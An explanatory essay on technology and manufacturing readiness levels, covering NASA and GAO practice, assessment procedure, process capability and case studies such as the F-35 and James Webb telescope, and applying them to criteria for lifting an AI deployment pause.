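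John Mankins at NASA added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s to cover the finished system, and NASA had extended the scale to nine levels by 1991. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) gave each level an explanation, an example and a rough cost.

### The nine levels

The table follows the US Defense Department's version for hardware, as presented by GAO. A "breadboard" is a rough working model that engineers build in a laboratory.

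| Level | What the developers have done | Evidence an assessor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported the basic principles | Published research on those principles |
| 2 | Worked out a possible application | Publications that outline the application, with supporting analysis |
| 3 | Proved the concept by analysis and experiment | Laboratory measurements, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Made the components work together in a laboratory | Breadboard test results, with an estimate of how the breadboard differs from the planned system |
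| 5 | Made the components work in a relevant environment | Results from a breadboard joined to its supporting parts in simulated operating conditions, with an account of how those conditions differ from real ones |
| 6 | Made a prototype work in a relevant environment | Test results from a prototype close to the planned performance, weight and volume, with a list of unsolved problems |
| 7 | Made a prototype work in its operational environment | Results from tests in real conditions, with plans for fixing any problems |
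| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it by testing | Tests of the final version across the full range of expected conditions |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in real missions | Reports from operational use |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 means testing a technology in a relevant environment instead of a laboratory, where its developers can keep conditions easy. A relevant environment has to reproduce the main stresses of real use but not every detail. Under GAO's guidance, assessors review the conditions each technology will meet in use and identify those that threaten it. Much of the judgement in a rating goes into that choice, because leaving out a difficult condition lets a technology earn the same rating on an easier test.

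At level 6 the environment can stay the same, but the test has to use a prototype that resembles the final system. Engineers can often test the prototype on the ground. Mankins describes an exception, a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, and only space combines all three, so a working model has to fly before the radiator can reach level 6.

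Level 7 requires a prototype at or near full scale in the real operating environment. Mankins cites the Mars Pathfinder rover as a demonstration for later small rovers of the same design. He expected engineers to take this step only when a technology was critical to the mission and fairly risky, because it costs a large fraction of what the finished system does. He also thought its main purpose was to give managers confidence, more than to advance the research.

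A technology can reach level 9 only through use. For a spacecraft, Mankins includes in this level the small fixes that engineers make in the first 30 days or so after launch. If a rule required level 9 before release, a deployment pause could never end, because the pause would prevent the use needed to reach that level. The highest level that such a rule could sensibly require is 8, and even level 7 would mean allowing some limited trial in real conditions.

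### One technology from level 4 to level 7

Suppose a company has a new solar-cell material that could increase the power from a satellite's panels. Mankins uses this example to illustrate level 5, and the other steps here are hypothetical.

For level 4, engineers wire some cells into a small panel and measure its output under a lamp on a laboratory bench. A breadboard test report justifies the rating. It records who ran the test and when, and gives an estimate of how far the panel falls short of what a satellite would need. The report shows an assessor that the parts work together, but not how they behave in a vacuum.

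For level 5, the engineers make the cells into a solar "blanket", connect it to power supplies and a supporting structure, and run it in a thermal vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. They write an environmental test report that compares the output with their predictions and lists the differences between the chamber and orbit. If radiation is what is most likely to ruin this material and the chamber has no radiation source, the assessors should refuse the level 5 rating, however good the results look.

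Level 6 requires a prototype wing close to the planned size, weight and power, including its hinges and motors. The engineers shake it as a rocket launch would, then heat and cool it repeatedly in a larger chamber. In their prototype test report, they have to explain how the results compared with expectations and which problems remain. If weightlessness might stop the wing from unfolding properly, the assessors could insist on a flight test, as with Mankins's radiator.

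For level 7, the company flies a nearly full-scale wing on a test satellite and draws power from it for several months. The flight test report compares the results with the requirements and describes how the engineers will fix any faults before they finalize the design.

The object being rated has changed along the way, from a small panel to a complete wing. The *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017) from ECSS, which sets European space standards, describe the same change for a new transistor. Assessors rate it alone at the low levels, then as part of an amplifier, and finally as part of a spacecraft. Someone who hears that a technology "is at level 6" therefore needs to ask which object the assessors rated.

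### Versions, environments and dates

The same number can also mean different things on different scales. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its version in 2013, it added a new level 5 for tests of models smaller than full scale. According to ECSS, Mankins's levels 5 and 6 became levels 6 and 7, and his level 7, a prototype demonstration in space, was dropped.

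US agencies also define the levels differently. The Defense Department's level 7 requires a prototype in its operational environment, while the Energy Department's accepts a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment, such as a waste-treatment plant running on simulated waste. A law that ended a pause at "TRL 7" without naming a version would leave it unclear which requirements applied.

A rating applies only to a particular use. ECSS warns that a technology at level 9 in one application can fall as far as level 4 in another if the environment or performance requirements differ enough. Ratings also go out of date. The experts GAO consulted estimated that a rating stays current for one to six months, depending on the type of technology and how quickly it changes.

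Héder gives the cryptographic example of SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint for a digital message so that people can detect tampering. When it was new, even a rich government could not in practice have forged a message with a matching fingerprint. By 2015, the necessary computing power cost around $100,000 to rent. SHA-1 had not changed, but the attackers' computers had improved. Héder concludes that a rating for information technology means very little unless it names an environment and a date.

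Many AI safeguards, like the SHA-1 hash function, can become less secure as attacks improve. A solar panel in orbit faces the same physics every year, but people who try to get around a misuse filter learn from each other and get better tools, so a certificate of readiness for such a filter would need an expiry date.

For information technology, GAO counts the security environment as part of the operating conditions, including the nature of the adversary and the methods of attack. An assessor following this approach would not rate a filter at level 5 for blocking a list of known bad requests if the real threat was skilled people inventing new ones. Software is still hard to rate, however. Experts told GAO that they can often judge software built into a machine by watching the machine, but a standalone program has no physical behaviour to observe. They advised putting a software engineer on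 every team that rates software and agreeing beforehand what evidence would count.

### From a planning language to a gate for money

In the late 1990s the Pentagon planned to raise spending on new weapons to about $60 billion in fiscal year 2001, 40% more than in 1997. Earlier programmes had run badly late and over budget, and a Senate committee asked GAO to investigate. GAO applied NASA's scale to 23 technologies. Its *Best Practices* (1999) reported that programmes did better when they matured new technology before putting it into a product. According to Héder, GAO recommended that the Defense Department acquire nothing below level 7.

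The department adopted the scale and wrote a handbook for using it. Suppliers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin then had to use it as well. Congress has since required by law that technology be demonstrated in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, before full development of a major weapon can start, though officials can waive this requirement.

Other agencies set about the same threshold. The Energy Department, which published an assessment guide in 2009, expects level 6 before it approves a project's baseline plan. Most of NASA's major projects in recent years have reported reaching level 6 by their preliminary design review. GAO still recommends level 7 before system development begins, but accepts level 6 where a test in real conditions is impractical, as it often is in space.

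Cost helps explain why the gates exist. Mankins estimated that level 4 probably costs several times as much to reach as level 3, and level 5 several times as much again. Level 8 is typically the most expensive. Héder cites a Boeing chief scientist who found in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached level 6 before committing 10% of their total funds. A review at level 6 can therefore stop a bad project while most of the money is unspent. For AI, where the worry is harm more than wasted money, the equivalent point would be the last one at which a developer can still easily reverse course. That would be before the developer publishes a model's weights, for example.

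The scale reached European research funding through the space industry. The European Space Agency adopted it in the mid-2000s. In 2011 an expert group drawn largely from big industrial firms recommended that the European Union use it for all its research and development. From 2014, many calls for proposals under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, specified readiness levels. One call, on paper-based electronics, was for projects meant to start at level 3 and reach level 5.

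Héder argues that much of the original system was lost when the EU adopted it. NASA's basic programmes covered levels 1 to 4 and its focused programmes covered levels 3 to 7, so the two overlapped before a handover. The EU used strict cut-offs instead. Its grants for taking a technology from level 6 to level 9 were typically €1 million to €2 million, about the same as for earlier stages, although Héder estimates that the later stages cost more than ten times as much. For most fields outside space and weapons, the EU also gave no guidance on what each level required. According to EURAXESS, the European Commission's information service for researchers, the scale in EU projects is "self-declared", meaning that researchers applying for money rate their own work.

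The scale's wording became more general as its use spread. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, replaced NASA's "component and/or breadboard" with "product and/or process" in its *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Scale*. This change lets more kinds of applicant use the scale but gives an assessor less to check. EARTO, an association of European research organisations, argued in *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool* that the definitions should be adapted to EU funding because the scale does not account for feedback between stages of innovation.

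Héder also thinks the EU's advisers expected too few failures. Nine levels mean eight steps, so if 10% of projects drop out at each step, only 43% of the ideas that start at level 1 reach level 9 (0.9⁸). With a 20% drop-out rate, the figure is 17%. These rates are hypothetical, but NASA's 1991 plan did assume that the agency would end some basic projects every year to make room for new ones. A pause that depended on one particular safeguard maturing could therefore last indefinitely, so its drafters should allow for substitutes.

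When engineers use the scale for planning, a low rating is useful information. When funding depends on the rating, a low one can end the project, so developers have a reason to inflate it. Héder predicted that EU applicants would abuse the scale, but he was writing in 2016 and 2017, when hardly any of the projects had finished, and he had no data on the results.

The older use continues alongside the newer one. In NASA's aeronautics research, work usually moves from fundamental research to larger systems at level 3 or 4, but there is no firm rule. GAO likewise encourages programmes to assess themselves informally between gates. Project staff can do these assessments, and the results stay with the people managing the work.

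### An assessment in five steps

A formal technology readiness assessment (TRA) has more riding on it, and GAO sets out five steps for doing one.

**1. Plan the assessment and choose the team.** The programme manager or the technology's developer drafts a plan. It states who will receive the report, which definitions of the levels apply, what kinds of evidence will count and how the team will handle disagreement. GAO recommends a team of three to five specialists experienced in judging maturity. They might be retired or work at universities or government laboratories, but they must come from outside the programme and sign statements of independence. The programme manager often recruits them, which is the weak point of this arrangement. If a field has too few experts for a fully independent team, GAO suggests that a separate board review the team's work. Frontier AI may well be one of those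 fields, since so many of its specialists work for a handful of companies.

**2. Identify the critical technologies.** A technology is critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within the set cost and schedule. The programme manager usually starts with a work breakdown structure, a chart that divides the product into smaller and smaller parts. For each part, the manager asks technical questions, such as whether it has been modified or is meant to be used somewhere it was not designed for, and programme questions, such as whether a poor understanding of it could affect cost, schedule or performance. A part goes on a provisional list if the answer to at least one question of each kind is "yes". The team then adds or removes items and records its reasons, including its reasons for leaving things out.

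Listing too many critical technologies spreads effort thinly, but leaving one out can be disastrous because the team will not rate it. Familiarity with a technology is a common cause of omissions. In 2002 GAO found that the US Army had failed to identify all the critical technologies in the Crusader, a planned mobile howitzer. The Defense Department attributed this partly to the Army's long experience with some of those technologies.

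**3. The team assesses each technology against the evidence.** The team and the programme manager first agree on what evidence would justify a given level. The team then reads the test reports and drawings, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks that the tested object and the test environment were good enough and that the tests were repeated enough times for the results to be statistically significant. If the evidence falls short, the team asks for more. Occasionally it concludes that the tests were too poor to support any rating.

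When assessors group several technologies, the group takes the lowest rating among them. A group with nine technologies at level 8 and one at level 4 is rated level 4. An average would hide the one that could make the project fail. Some agencies use a "calculator", a standard set of questions that produces a level. Supporters say it makes ratings repeatable, while critics worry that assessors will answer the questions without thinking.

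**4. Write the report.** The report rates each critical technology and cites the evidence by chapter or page. Managers check it for factual errors and reply in writing. They can dispute a rating, but they have to support their objection with analysis or test results. Both views then go to the decision-makers.

**5. Use the findings.** The report should arrive early enough for decision-makers to act on it. GAO says that an assessment "is not a pass/fail exercise", but it comes close to being one at a funding gate, because officials want to know whether each critical technology has reached the required level. They can still go ahead with an immature technology. The assessment shows that doing so is risky, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

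GAO judges a readiness assessment by whether it is credible, objective, reliable and useful. A credible assessment reflects an understanding of what the system must do and where it will operate. An objective one relies on trustworthy data and is free from bias or outside influence. A reliable one follows a disciplined process that others could repeat, and a useful one produces a report detailed and timely enough to act on. A criterion for lifting an AI pause would need all four qualities, but reliability bears most directly on whether two honest assessors would reach the same answer. Most of the procedure's paperwork supports reliability, since a second team could use the recorded definitions, evidence and reasons to check the first team's rating.

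### The maturation plan

If a critical technology is not mature enough, the programme can switch to a more mature alternative, ask the users to relax their requirements, or keep working on the technology, which requires a technology maturation plan. GAO considers it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then proceed as if it will mature on schedule.

The programme manager appoints someone to lead the planning. That person gathers the ratings and test data, estimates the risks to cost and schedule, and drafts a plan for the manager and the chief engineer to approve. For each immature technology, the plan lists the tasks and the organisation responsible for them, along with a budget, a timetable and a target level for each milestone. It also specifies what result would justify claiming the next level, and what the programme will do if the result falls short. The manager then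 carries out the plan and updates it as test results come in. Past progress is a poor guide to the timetable, because moving from level 6 to level 7 may take far more work than from level 3 to level 4.

The maturation plan is the part of the procedure that could apply most directly to a pause. If OpenAI had written its September promise of "additional safeguards" as a maturation plan, it would have had to name each safeguard, its current readiness level, the test it still had to pass and the fallback if it failed.

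A programme's backup technologies can matter as much as its planned ones. In 2004, the US Navy began developing the P-8A, a patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737, when none of its four critical technologies was mature. The programme had identified a mature backup for each, and officials said the aircraft could meet its minimum requirements with the backups. By 2008, the programme had replaced one of the four technologies with backups.

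## How manufacturing readiness tests repeatable production

The Navy also used the P-8A to try out manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs). A high rating for the technology does not show that a factory can build the product, because senior engineers may have built the prototype by hand, choosing the best components from a large batch and adjusting it until it worked. A factory has to get the same result hundreds of times, with ordinary staff and whatever parts the suppliers send.

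GE Healthcare went through both stages with a new scintillator, the material in a CT scanner that turns X-rays into visible light. GAO described the case in a 2010 study of manufacturing risk. The company began laboratory work in 2001, tested thousands of alternatives and settled on a garnet-based compound with the right optical properties. It then built two pilot plants, the second larger than the first, to test whether it could make enough of the material at high enough quality. The full-scale plant was ready 18 months before the product launch.

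### The ten levels

A working group of US defence officials and industry representatives began designing the scale in 2004, and the Defense Department introduced it in 2005. The table condenses the department's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* and adds the matching technology levels from GAO's study.

| MRL | What the manufacturer has done | Stage of a weapons programme | Matching TRL |
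|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Worked out what making the product would involve and tested the ideas by analysis or experiment | Early research | 1–3 |
| 4 | Made the technology in a laboratory | Ready for technology development | 4 |
| 5–6 | Made prototype parts, then a prototype system, with some factory realism | Technology development | 5–6 |
| 7 | Made parts or systems in conditions close to those of the real factory | Full development | 7 |
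| 8 | Proved the process on a pilot line | Ready for low-rate production | 7 |
| 9 | Built the product at a low rate and met cost and quality targets | Ready for full-rate production | 8 |
| 10 | Built it at the full rate, with few further design changes | Full-rate production | 9 |

Low-rate production means building a limited number of units to test the production line before the factory speeds up. A product at level 8 can enter this stage, and the results determine whether it reaches level 9. An AI pause could loosen in the same way, with a small release supplying the evidence for a larger one. This would avoid the trap of requiring TRL 9 before any release.

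The test conditions become more realistic as the levels rise. A "production-relevant" environment has some of the people, tools and materials of a real shop floor. A "production-representative" one has as many of these as the design allows and no laboratory staff. A pilot line has all the important elements of the real production setting, including the lighting and cleanliness. The programme office and the contractor have to agree on the details for each product, so a rating partly reflects a negotiation between buyer and seller.

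Assessors examine nine areas:

- the technology and the industries that support it
- the design
- cost and funding
- materials, including suppliers
- process capability and control
- quality management
- the workforce
- facilities
- the management of manufacturing as a whole

Each area has its own requirements at each level. For materials, for instance, a manufacturer must have assessed its potential suppliers by level 3 and its most important direct suppliers by level 7. The Defense Department keeps revising its guide to these assessments, the deskbook. DSIAC's *New Release* (2025), a notice from a Pentagon information service, announced the 2025 version. MxD's *'Critical' Cyber Criteria Added to Manufacturing Readiness Levels* reports that an earlier edition added an appendix on protecting factory equipment from cyberattack.

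The Department calls the numbers unimportant. They rank the stages, but the steps between them are unequal, so a product at level 8 is not twice as ready as one at level 4. The electronics industry group iNEMI, in *Manufacturing Readiness Levels (MRLs)*, describes a rating as a "subjective, but expert, view". Official documents also differ on level 9, since the written definition calls for technologies to have reached TRL 9, while the detailed criteria in GAO's study put them at TRL 8.

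### Process capability

Process capability is the part of the assessment that two people can calculate and compare. It measures how much a product varies against how much variation the designers can tolerate. GAO recommended the measure to the Pentagon in 2002, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Manufacturing and Quality* tells programme managers to determine it. The usual index is:

Cpk = min[(upper limit − mean)/3σ, (mean − lower limit)/3σ]

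Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around their mean. The index divides the distance from the mean to the nearer limit by three standard deviations, and a higher value means fewer defects.

Suppose a factory makes steel shafts that must be between 9.94 and 10.06 mm wide, and they average 10.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The upper limit gives (10.06 − 10.02)/0.06 = 0.67, and the lower limit gives (10.02 − 9.94)/0.06 = 1.33. The Cpk is the smaller figure, 0.67. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the shafts will be too wide or too narrow.

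The factory can improve by moving the average back to the centre and then by reducing the spread.

| Process | Mean (mm) | σ (mm) | Cpk | Defects per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.00 + 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 22,800 |
| Centred | 10.00 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 2,700 |
| Centred, with less spread | 10.00 | 0.015 | 1.33 | 63 |
| The improved process after a small drift | 10.00 + 0.0225 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 6,200 |

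Many manufacturers require a Cpk of at least 1.33. For a centred process, this puts each limit four standard deviations from the mean and allows about 63 defects per million. In the last row, a drift of about a fiftieth of a millimetre, too small to notice on any single shaft, multiplies the defects by almost 100.

A buyer who tested ten shafts and found them all good could not tell whether the process that made them had 22,800 defects per million or 63. Even the original process, with 22,800, makes a good shaft almost 98% of the time, so it would produce ten good shafts in a row 79% of the time.

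### GAO's 2010 study

GAO investigated why weapons cost so much more to build than planned. Nearly two-thirds of the major programmes that had entered production since 2000 reported that their average unit cost rose by more than 5% after production began. GAO examined four programmes with known problems and two that were meeting their cost and schedule targets, and visited five commercial manufacturers.

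All four troubled programmes had neglected manufacturing during design and lacked people who understood it. Three had also managed their suppliers badly. The Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, which destroys ballistic missile warheads in flight, went into production before completing its qualification tests. Engineers built the early batches by hand, so the vehicles differ from one another, which GAO expected would make them difficult to refurbish. The main contractor for an air-launched missile let lower-tier suppliers report on their own capabilities and received defective parts. The H-1 helicopter programme began low-rate production before finishing its operational tests, so workers had to fix newly discovered problems on aircraft already on the assembly line. The fourth programme, an electromagnetic catapult for aircraft carriers, had trouble making compatible materials.

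The two successful programmes, the Lakota helicopter and a version of the Standard Missile 3, both used some form of manufacturing readiness criteria. This is fairly weak evidence for the criteria, because the Army bought the Lakota as an existing commercial helicopter, which was always likely to be easier to build on time, and GAO chose all six programmes knowing how they had turned out. Trials of the MRLs are also fairly weak evidence. The Army believed the MRLs had contributed to $426 million in benefits across seven programmes, but it had been making other improvements at the same time.

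GAO's comparison with commercial firms is more useful for anyone writing an exit criterion. The firms would not start production until their processes were under control, meaning results were stable enough to predict defects. GE Aviation ran a pilot line for turbine blades with its ordinary production workers, adjusted it until it was stable, then took it apart and rebuilt it in the factory with no changes allowed. The Pentagon's definition of level 8 also says that processes should be "under control", but its detailed criteria did not require manufacturers to meet their low-rate production targets until level 9. By then, officials have already decided to start production without the most important measurement.

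Making the scale compulsory proved difficult. A July 2008 draft policy would have required level 6 before full development and level 8 before low-rate production. The Army, Navy and Air Force each said they supported MRLs but saw limited value in formal assessments before the production decision. They worried about the growing number of assessments and the cost of proving several competing production lines. They also feared that officials would use the results to make go/no-go decisions, which is the purpose of an exit criterion.

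Nearly two years later, the policy was still unapproved. GAO recommended requiring MRLs across the department, and the Pentagon partly agreed, saying it would tailor manufacturing criteria to each programme. GAO objected that the Pentagon's reply did not mention MRLs or their specific benchmarks. Tailored criteria may suit unusual products, but they also let a programme negotiate its own standard. Assessors were also in short supply. The Air Force's manufacturing workforce had fallen by 37% in six years, from 518 people to 326.

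### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is a well-known case of production running ahead of testing. Production began in 2006, but the original development programme did not finish until March 2024, more than a decade late. This overlap, known as concurrency, gets aircraft to pilots sooner, but when testers find a flaw, engineers may have to correct it in every aircraft already built. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) lists concurrency and inadequate knowledge as the major causes of the programme's delays and rising costs. The estimated cost of acquiring the aircraft grew from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023.

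The F-35's manufacturing processes were still immature long after production began. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020), only about 3,000 of the airframe contractor's more than 10,000 key processes met preset design standards. The programme had extended operational testing by nine months, which delayed the decision on full-rate production. Deliveries continued, and GAO noted that more than 500 aircraft were already in the field. An AI rule that allowed a "limited" release would need to state a numerical limit, because low-rate production evidently did not keep the F-35 fleet small.

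High standards matter more as the number of processes grows. If each aircraft had 10,000 independent measurements, all from centred processes with a Cpk of exactly 1.33, about 47% of aircraft would still have at least one measurement outside its limits.

The programme repeated the pattern with Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of new hardware and software. The design of its main processor was immature, and the supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before. Under the contract, it could still earn part of the on-time delivery bonus for aircraft up to 60 days late.

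The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year because of delays and cost overruns. Defense One (2025) reported that when the Pentagon resumed accepting them in July 2024, it took aircraft with a "truncated" version of an upgrade. The pause therefore ended before the full product was ready. At the time of GAO's 2025 report, Lockheed planned to begin delivering combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade in 2026, three years late.

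GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time in which an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. Poor manufacturing could explain the decline, but so could the fleet's shortage of spare parts. GAO finished its annual report on production in June 2026, but the Pentagon blocked its release for the first time in more than 20 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Members of four congressional committees received the report, but only its title is public. Britain, which flies the aircraft, had not seen the report by September, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). GAO's latest public findings on F-35 production therefore date from September 2025.

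### Safe models and reliably safe processes

An AI developer that trains a model and finds it safe has something like a good prototype. The result applies to that model and doesn't show that the developer's next update will be safe, or the version that a bank adapts for its own customers. If a pause ended because one model had passed its tests, the developer could release dozens of later versions based on that result.

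The nearest equivalent to process capability would be how much safety test results vary between versions of a model. A developer could repeat a training run with different random starting values, then run the same tests on each resulting model. It could do the same for routine updates and for fine-tuned versions, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

Suppose testers try a fixed set of attacks on each version, and no version may give harmful help in more than 5% of them. Developer A's versions average 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Developer B's average 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Only the upper limit matters here, so A scores (5 − 3)/1.5 = 1.33 and B scores (5 − 2.6)/3.6 = 0.67. B's versions are safer on average, but if the results follow a bell curve, about one in 44 of them would exceed the limit, compared with about one in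 30,000 of A's.

Measuring the spread is much harder for AI than for shafts. A factory can measure hundreds of shafts in a day, but a frontier training run is so expensive that few developers would repeat one just to see how much the result varies. If A's figures came from only five runs, its true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, and its score could be below 0.5. Fine-tuning and small updates are cheaper to repeat, so a certifier could get better figures for those.

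According to the draft deskbook that GAO examined, manufacturing cannot mature until the technology and design are stable. But frontier developers change their data, methods and computing power from one model generation to the next, so a good record with updates to one model would be only weak evidence about its successor.

The analogy also fails once a model is finished, because its copies are identical, while every shaft is slightly different. Testing one copy tests them all, but people use those copies in different ways. One customer asks for recipes, another connects the model to a company's payment system, and a third spends a week looking for a way around its safeguards. Tests would have to cover a wide range of uses as well as versions, and an average result across those uses could hide a single very dangerous one.

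Defect rates that are acceptable in a factory may also be far too high for a model. A service that handled a billion requests a day and failed on 63 in every million would fail about 63,000 times a day. These failures would not be random, because an attacker who found one could repeat it on every copy of the model and tell others about it.

Identical copies make repairs easier. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy at once, whereas a fleet of aircraft might need years of retrofitting. Replacing the copies does not undo harm already done, and if the company has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

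## What a readiness level predicts and what it misses

Officials hold back money from projects with low readiness ratings because they expect immature technology to cause delays and extra costs. Several studies with small samples support the link with delays, but the link with cost is less certain. Nearly all of this research measures success by time and money, so it is poor evidence on whether highly rated products are safer.

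### Evidence on delay and cost

GAO still uses four products from its 1999 review to make the case for mature technology:

| Product | Levels of its key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8, 8 | None | None |

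The pattern is striking, but both failures were weapons and both successes were commercial products. The Jaguar's new technologies were cruise control and voice controls, while the Comanche needed a new engine, a new rotor, a new infrared sensor, a new helmet display and new electronics. GAO acknowledges that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also contributed to its problems.

According to GAO, the successful managers could also take longer to mature a technology, or relax a requirement so that an older technology would do. Weapons managers often faced fixed requirements and had to hope that the technology would mature in time. A high rating at the start may therefore partly reflect an organisation's freedom to wait. An AI developer that rushed a safeguard to level 7 to meet a deadline might not get the same benefit from the rating.

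*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports a larger comparison of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget, while the others averaged 32% growth in development cost and a delay of 20 months. The comparison was not randomised, though, and an easy project is more likely to have mature technology in the first place.

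In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (2007), Dubos, Saleh and Braun measured delays in 28 NASA programmes as a share of each programme's original schedule, so a four-year project that took six years had slipped by 50%.

| Level at the start | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slip | 78% | 57% | 20% | 19% | 7% |

They then fitted a curve to these averages:

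average slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, the expected slip falls by about 43% with each extra level. The curve explains 94% of the variation among the five averages, but individual programmes were much more scattered. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on schedule, while a similar curve for the worst cases gives a slip of about 210% at level 4. With only about six programmes per level, one very late project can change an average a lot.

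Edmund Conrow, a specialist in project risk, disputed results like these. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report that when he redid the calculations, correcting for the small number of data points, the share of variation explained fell to 52% in one case and 2% in another. In his own analysis of data from an earlier NASA cost study, readiness explained 26% of the variation in schedule changes. That would be useful to a manager, but most of the variation would still have other causes.

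El-Khoury and Kenley also examined how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to mature at NASA. They found that the remaining time was very hard to predict up to level 5, with a standard deviation of more than ten years, and much easier to predict from level 6, where the standard deviation fell to 5.6 years. They regard this as support for GAO's advice to wait until level 7. But most of the drop comes from a single technology, the tiltrotor (the tilting engines and rotors of the V-22 Osprey), which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. The sample also leaves out every technology that NASA abandoned early, so it cannot show how often technologies with low ratings fail.

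For weapons, the evidence on cost changed as the analysis improved. In *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters*, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) started with 128 programmes from GAO's reports, removed ships and programmes with too little data, and picked 32 of the remaining 54 at random. They grouped the programmes by maturity and fitted curves that seemed to explain about 99% of both the delay and the growth in unit cost before the design review. More than half of the programmes were still unfinished.

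Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, concluded, however, that following GAO's advice on technology maturity affected schedules but not costs. Following its advice on design maturity, which GAO measures by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, reduced both delay and cost growth. Olechowski and colleagues describe what appears to be the same analysis as covering 37 weapon systems. Katz's dissertation, which has the same title, adds that he found no good evidence that the Pentagon's own, different maturity guidance affected delay or cost growth.

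The result on design maturity suggests that settling the design of the whole system matters at least as much as showing that its new parts work. For an AI safeguard, that would mean settling how the filter, monitoring and staff procedures fit together before running the decisive tests.

A formal readiness assessment may not help much by itself. Olechowski and colleagues cite research by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between conducting an assessment and programme performance. A law that required AI companies to obtain readiness ratings, but not to reach a particular level, might therefore achieve very little.

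These studies are probably most useful for planning how long a pause will last. If a government expected its chosen safeguards to take 12 months to finish, and they slipped as much as NASA's level 4 programmes did, they would take 21 months. Nobody knows whether AI safeguards slip at the same rate as spacecraft, but the government would be unwise to plan for no slip.

### Why averaging levels misleads

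Technology and manufacturing readiness levels are ranks with unequal steps between them. Like runners' places in a race, they don't show how far apart two ranks are, so adding or averaging them has no clear meaning.

Suppose one AI system relies on three safeguards, all at readiness level 7, and another relies on three at levels 9, 9 and 3. Both average 7. Engineers have shown a prototype of every safeguard in the first system working in real conditions. In the second, one safeguard is still a laboratory experiment, and if an attacker needs to defeat only that one, the other two add no protection.

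One response is to give the levels better numbers. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, warns that averaging ordinary levels introduces errors, and he used expert judgements to estimate how far apart the levels really are. El-Khoury and Kenley give an earlier version of his formula, for which experts compared every pair of levels:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

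The adjusted scale makes the top steps much larger than the bottom ones, which fits the experience that late stages cost the most. But it makes the averaging problem worse. The system at 7, 7 and 7 now averages 4.5 and the one at 9, 9 and 3 averages 6.3, so the system with the untested safeguard looks clearly more mature. El-Khoury and Kenley object instead that nobody knows what it means for one technology to be "2.5 times more mature" than another. They would rather ask experts about something definite, such as the odds of finishing on time.

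Dubos and colleagues needed a single readiness level for each NASA programme, so they averaged its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounded down. They reasoned that cheap components were unlikely to delay a programme. That may be true, but cost is a poor guide to danger. In 1986, for example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

The usual remedy is GAO's rule that a group of technologies is rated at the level of its least mature part. This rule can exaggerate the work left to do. An engineering manager at the oil company BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency. Its new outlet valves had not been tested under the sea and were at level 3, so the whole device dropped to level 3, which alarmed management. A test in a pressure chamber would have quickly raised the valves to level 5.

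That drawback is acceptable for an AI pause. If a safeguard has a low rating only because nobody has run an easy test, the developer can run it. Averaging the ratings would let a developer offset an untested safeguard by improving the ones that already work.

### The James Webb telescope

The minimum rule still treats the parts separately, and parts that work on their own can fail when combined. In January 2007, NASA judged the critical technologies for the James Webb Space Telescope mature, at level 6. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, more than eight years later than NASA had planned in 2007.

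One of those technologies was the thin material for the five-layer sunshield, which is about the size of a tennis court. The material worked, but the full shield tore in several places when technicians practised folding and unfolding it in 2017. In 2018, fasteners came loose from its cover when engineers shook the spacecraft with sound to imitate a launch. The 2007 rating could not have revealed either problem, because nobody had yet built the complete shield or attached it to the spacecraft.

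Immature integration was only one cause of the delay. An independent panel in 2010 blamed the early overruns mainly on poor budgeting and management. A defender of the scale could point out that level 6 was never a guarantee of a finished telescope, and that the project might have gone worse with unproven mirrors and detectors. Once in space, the telescope worked very well.

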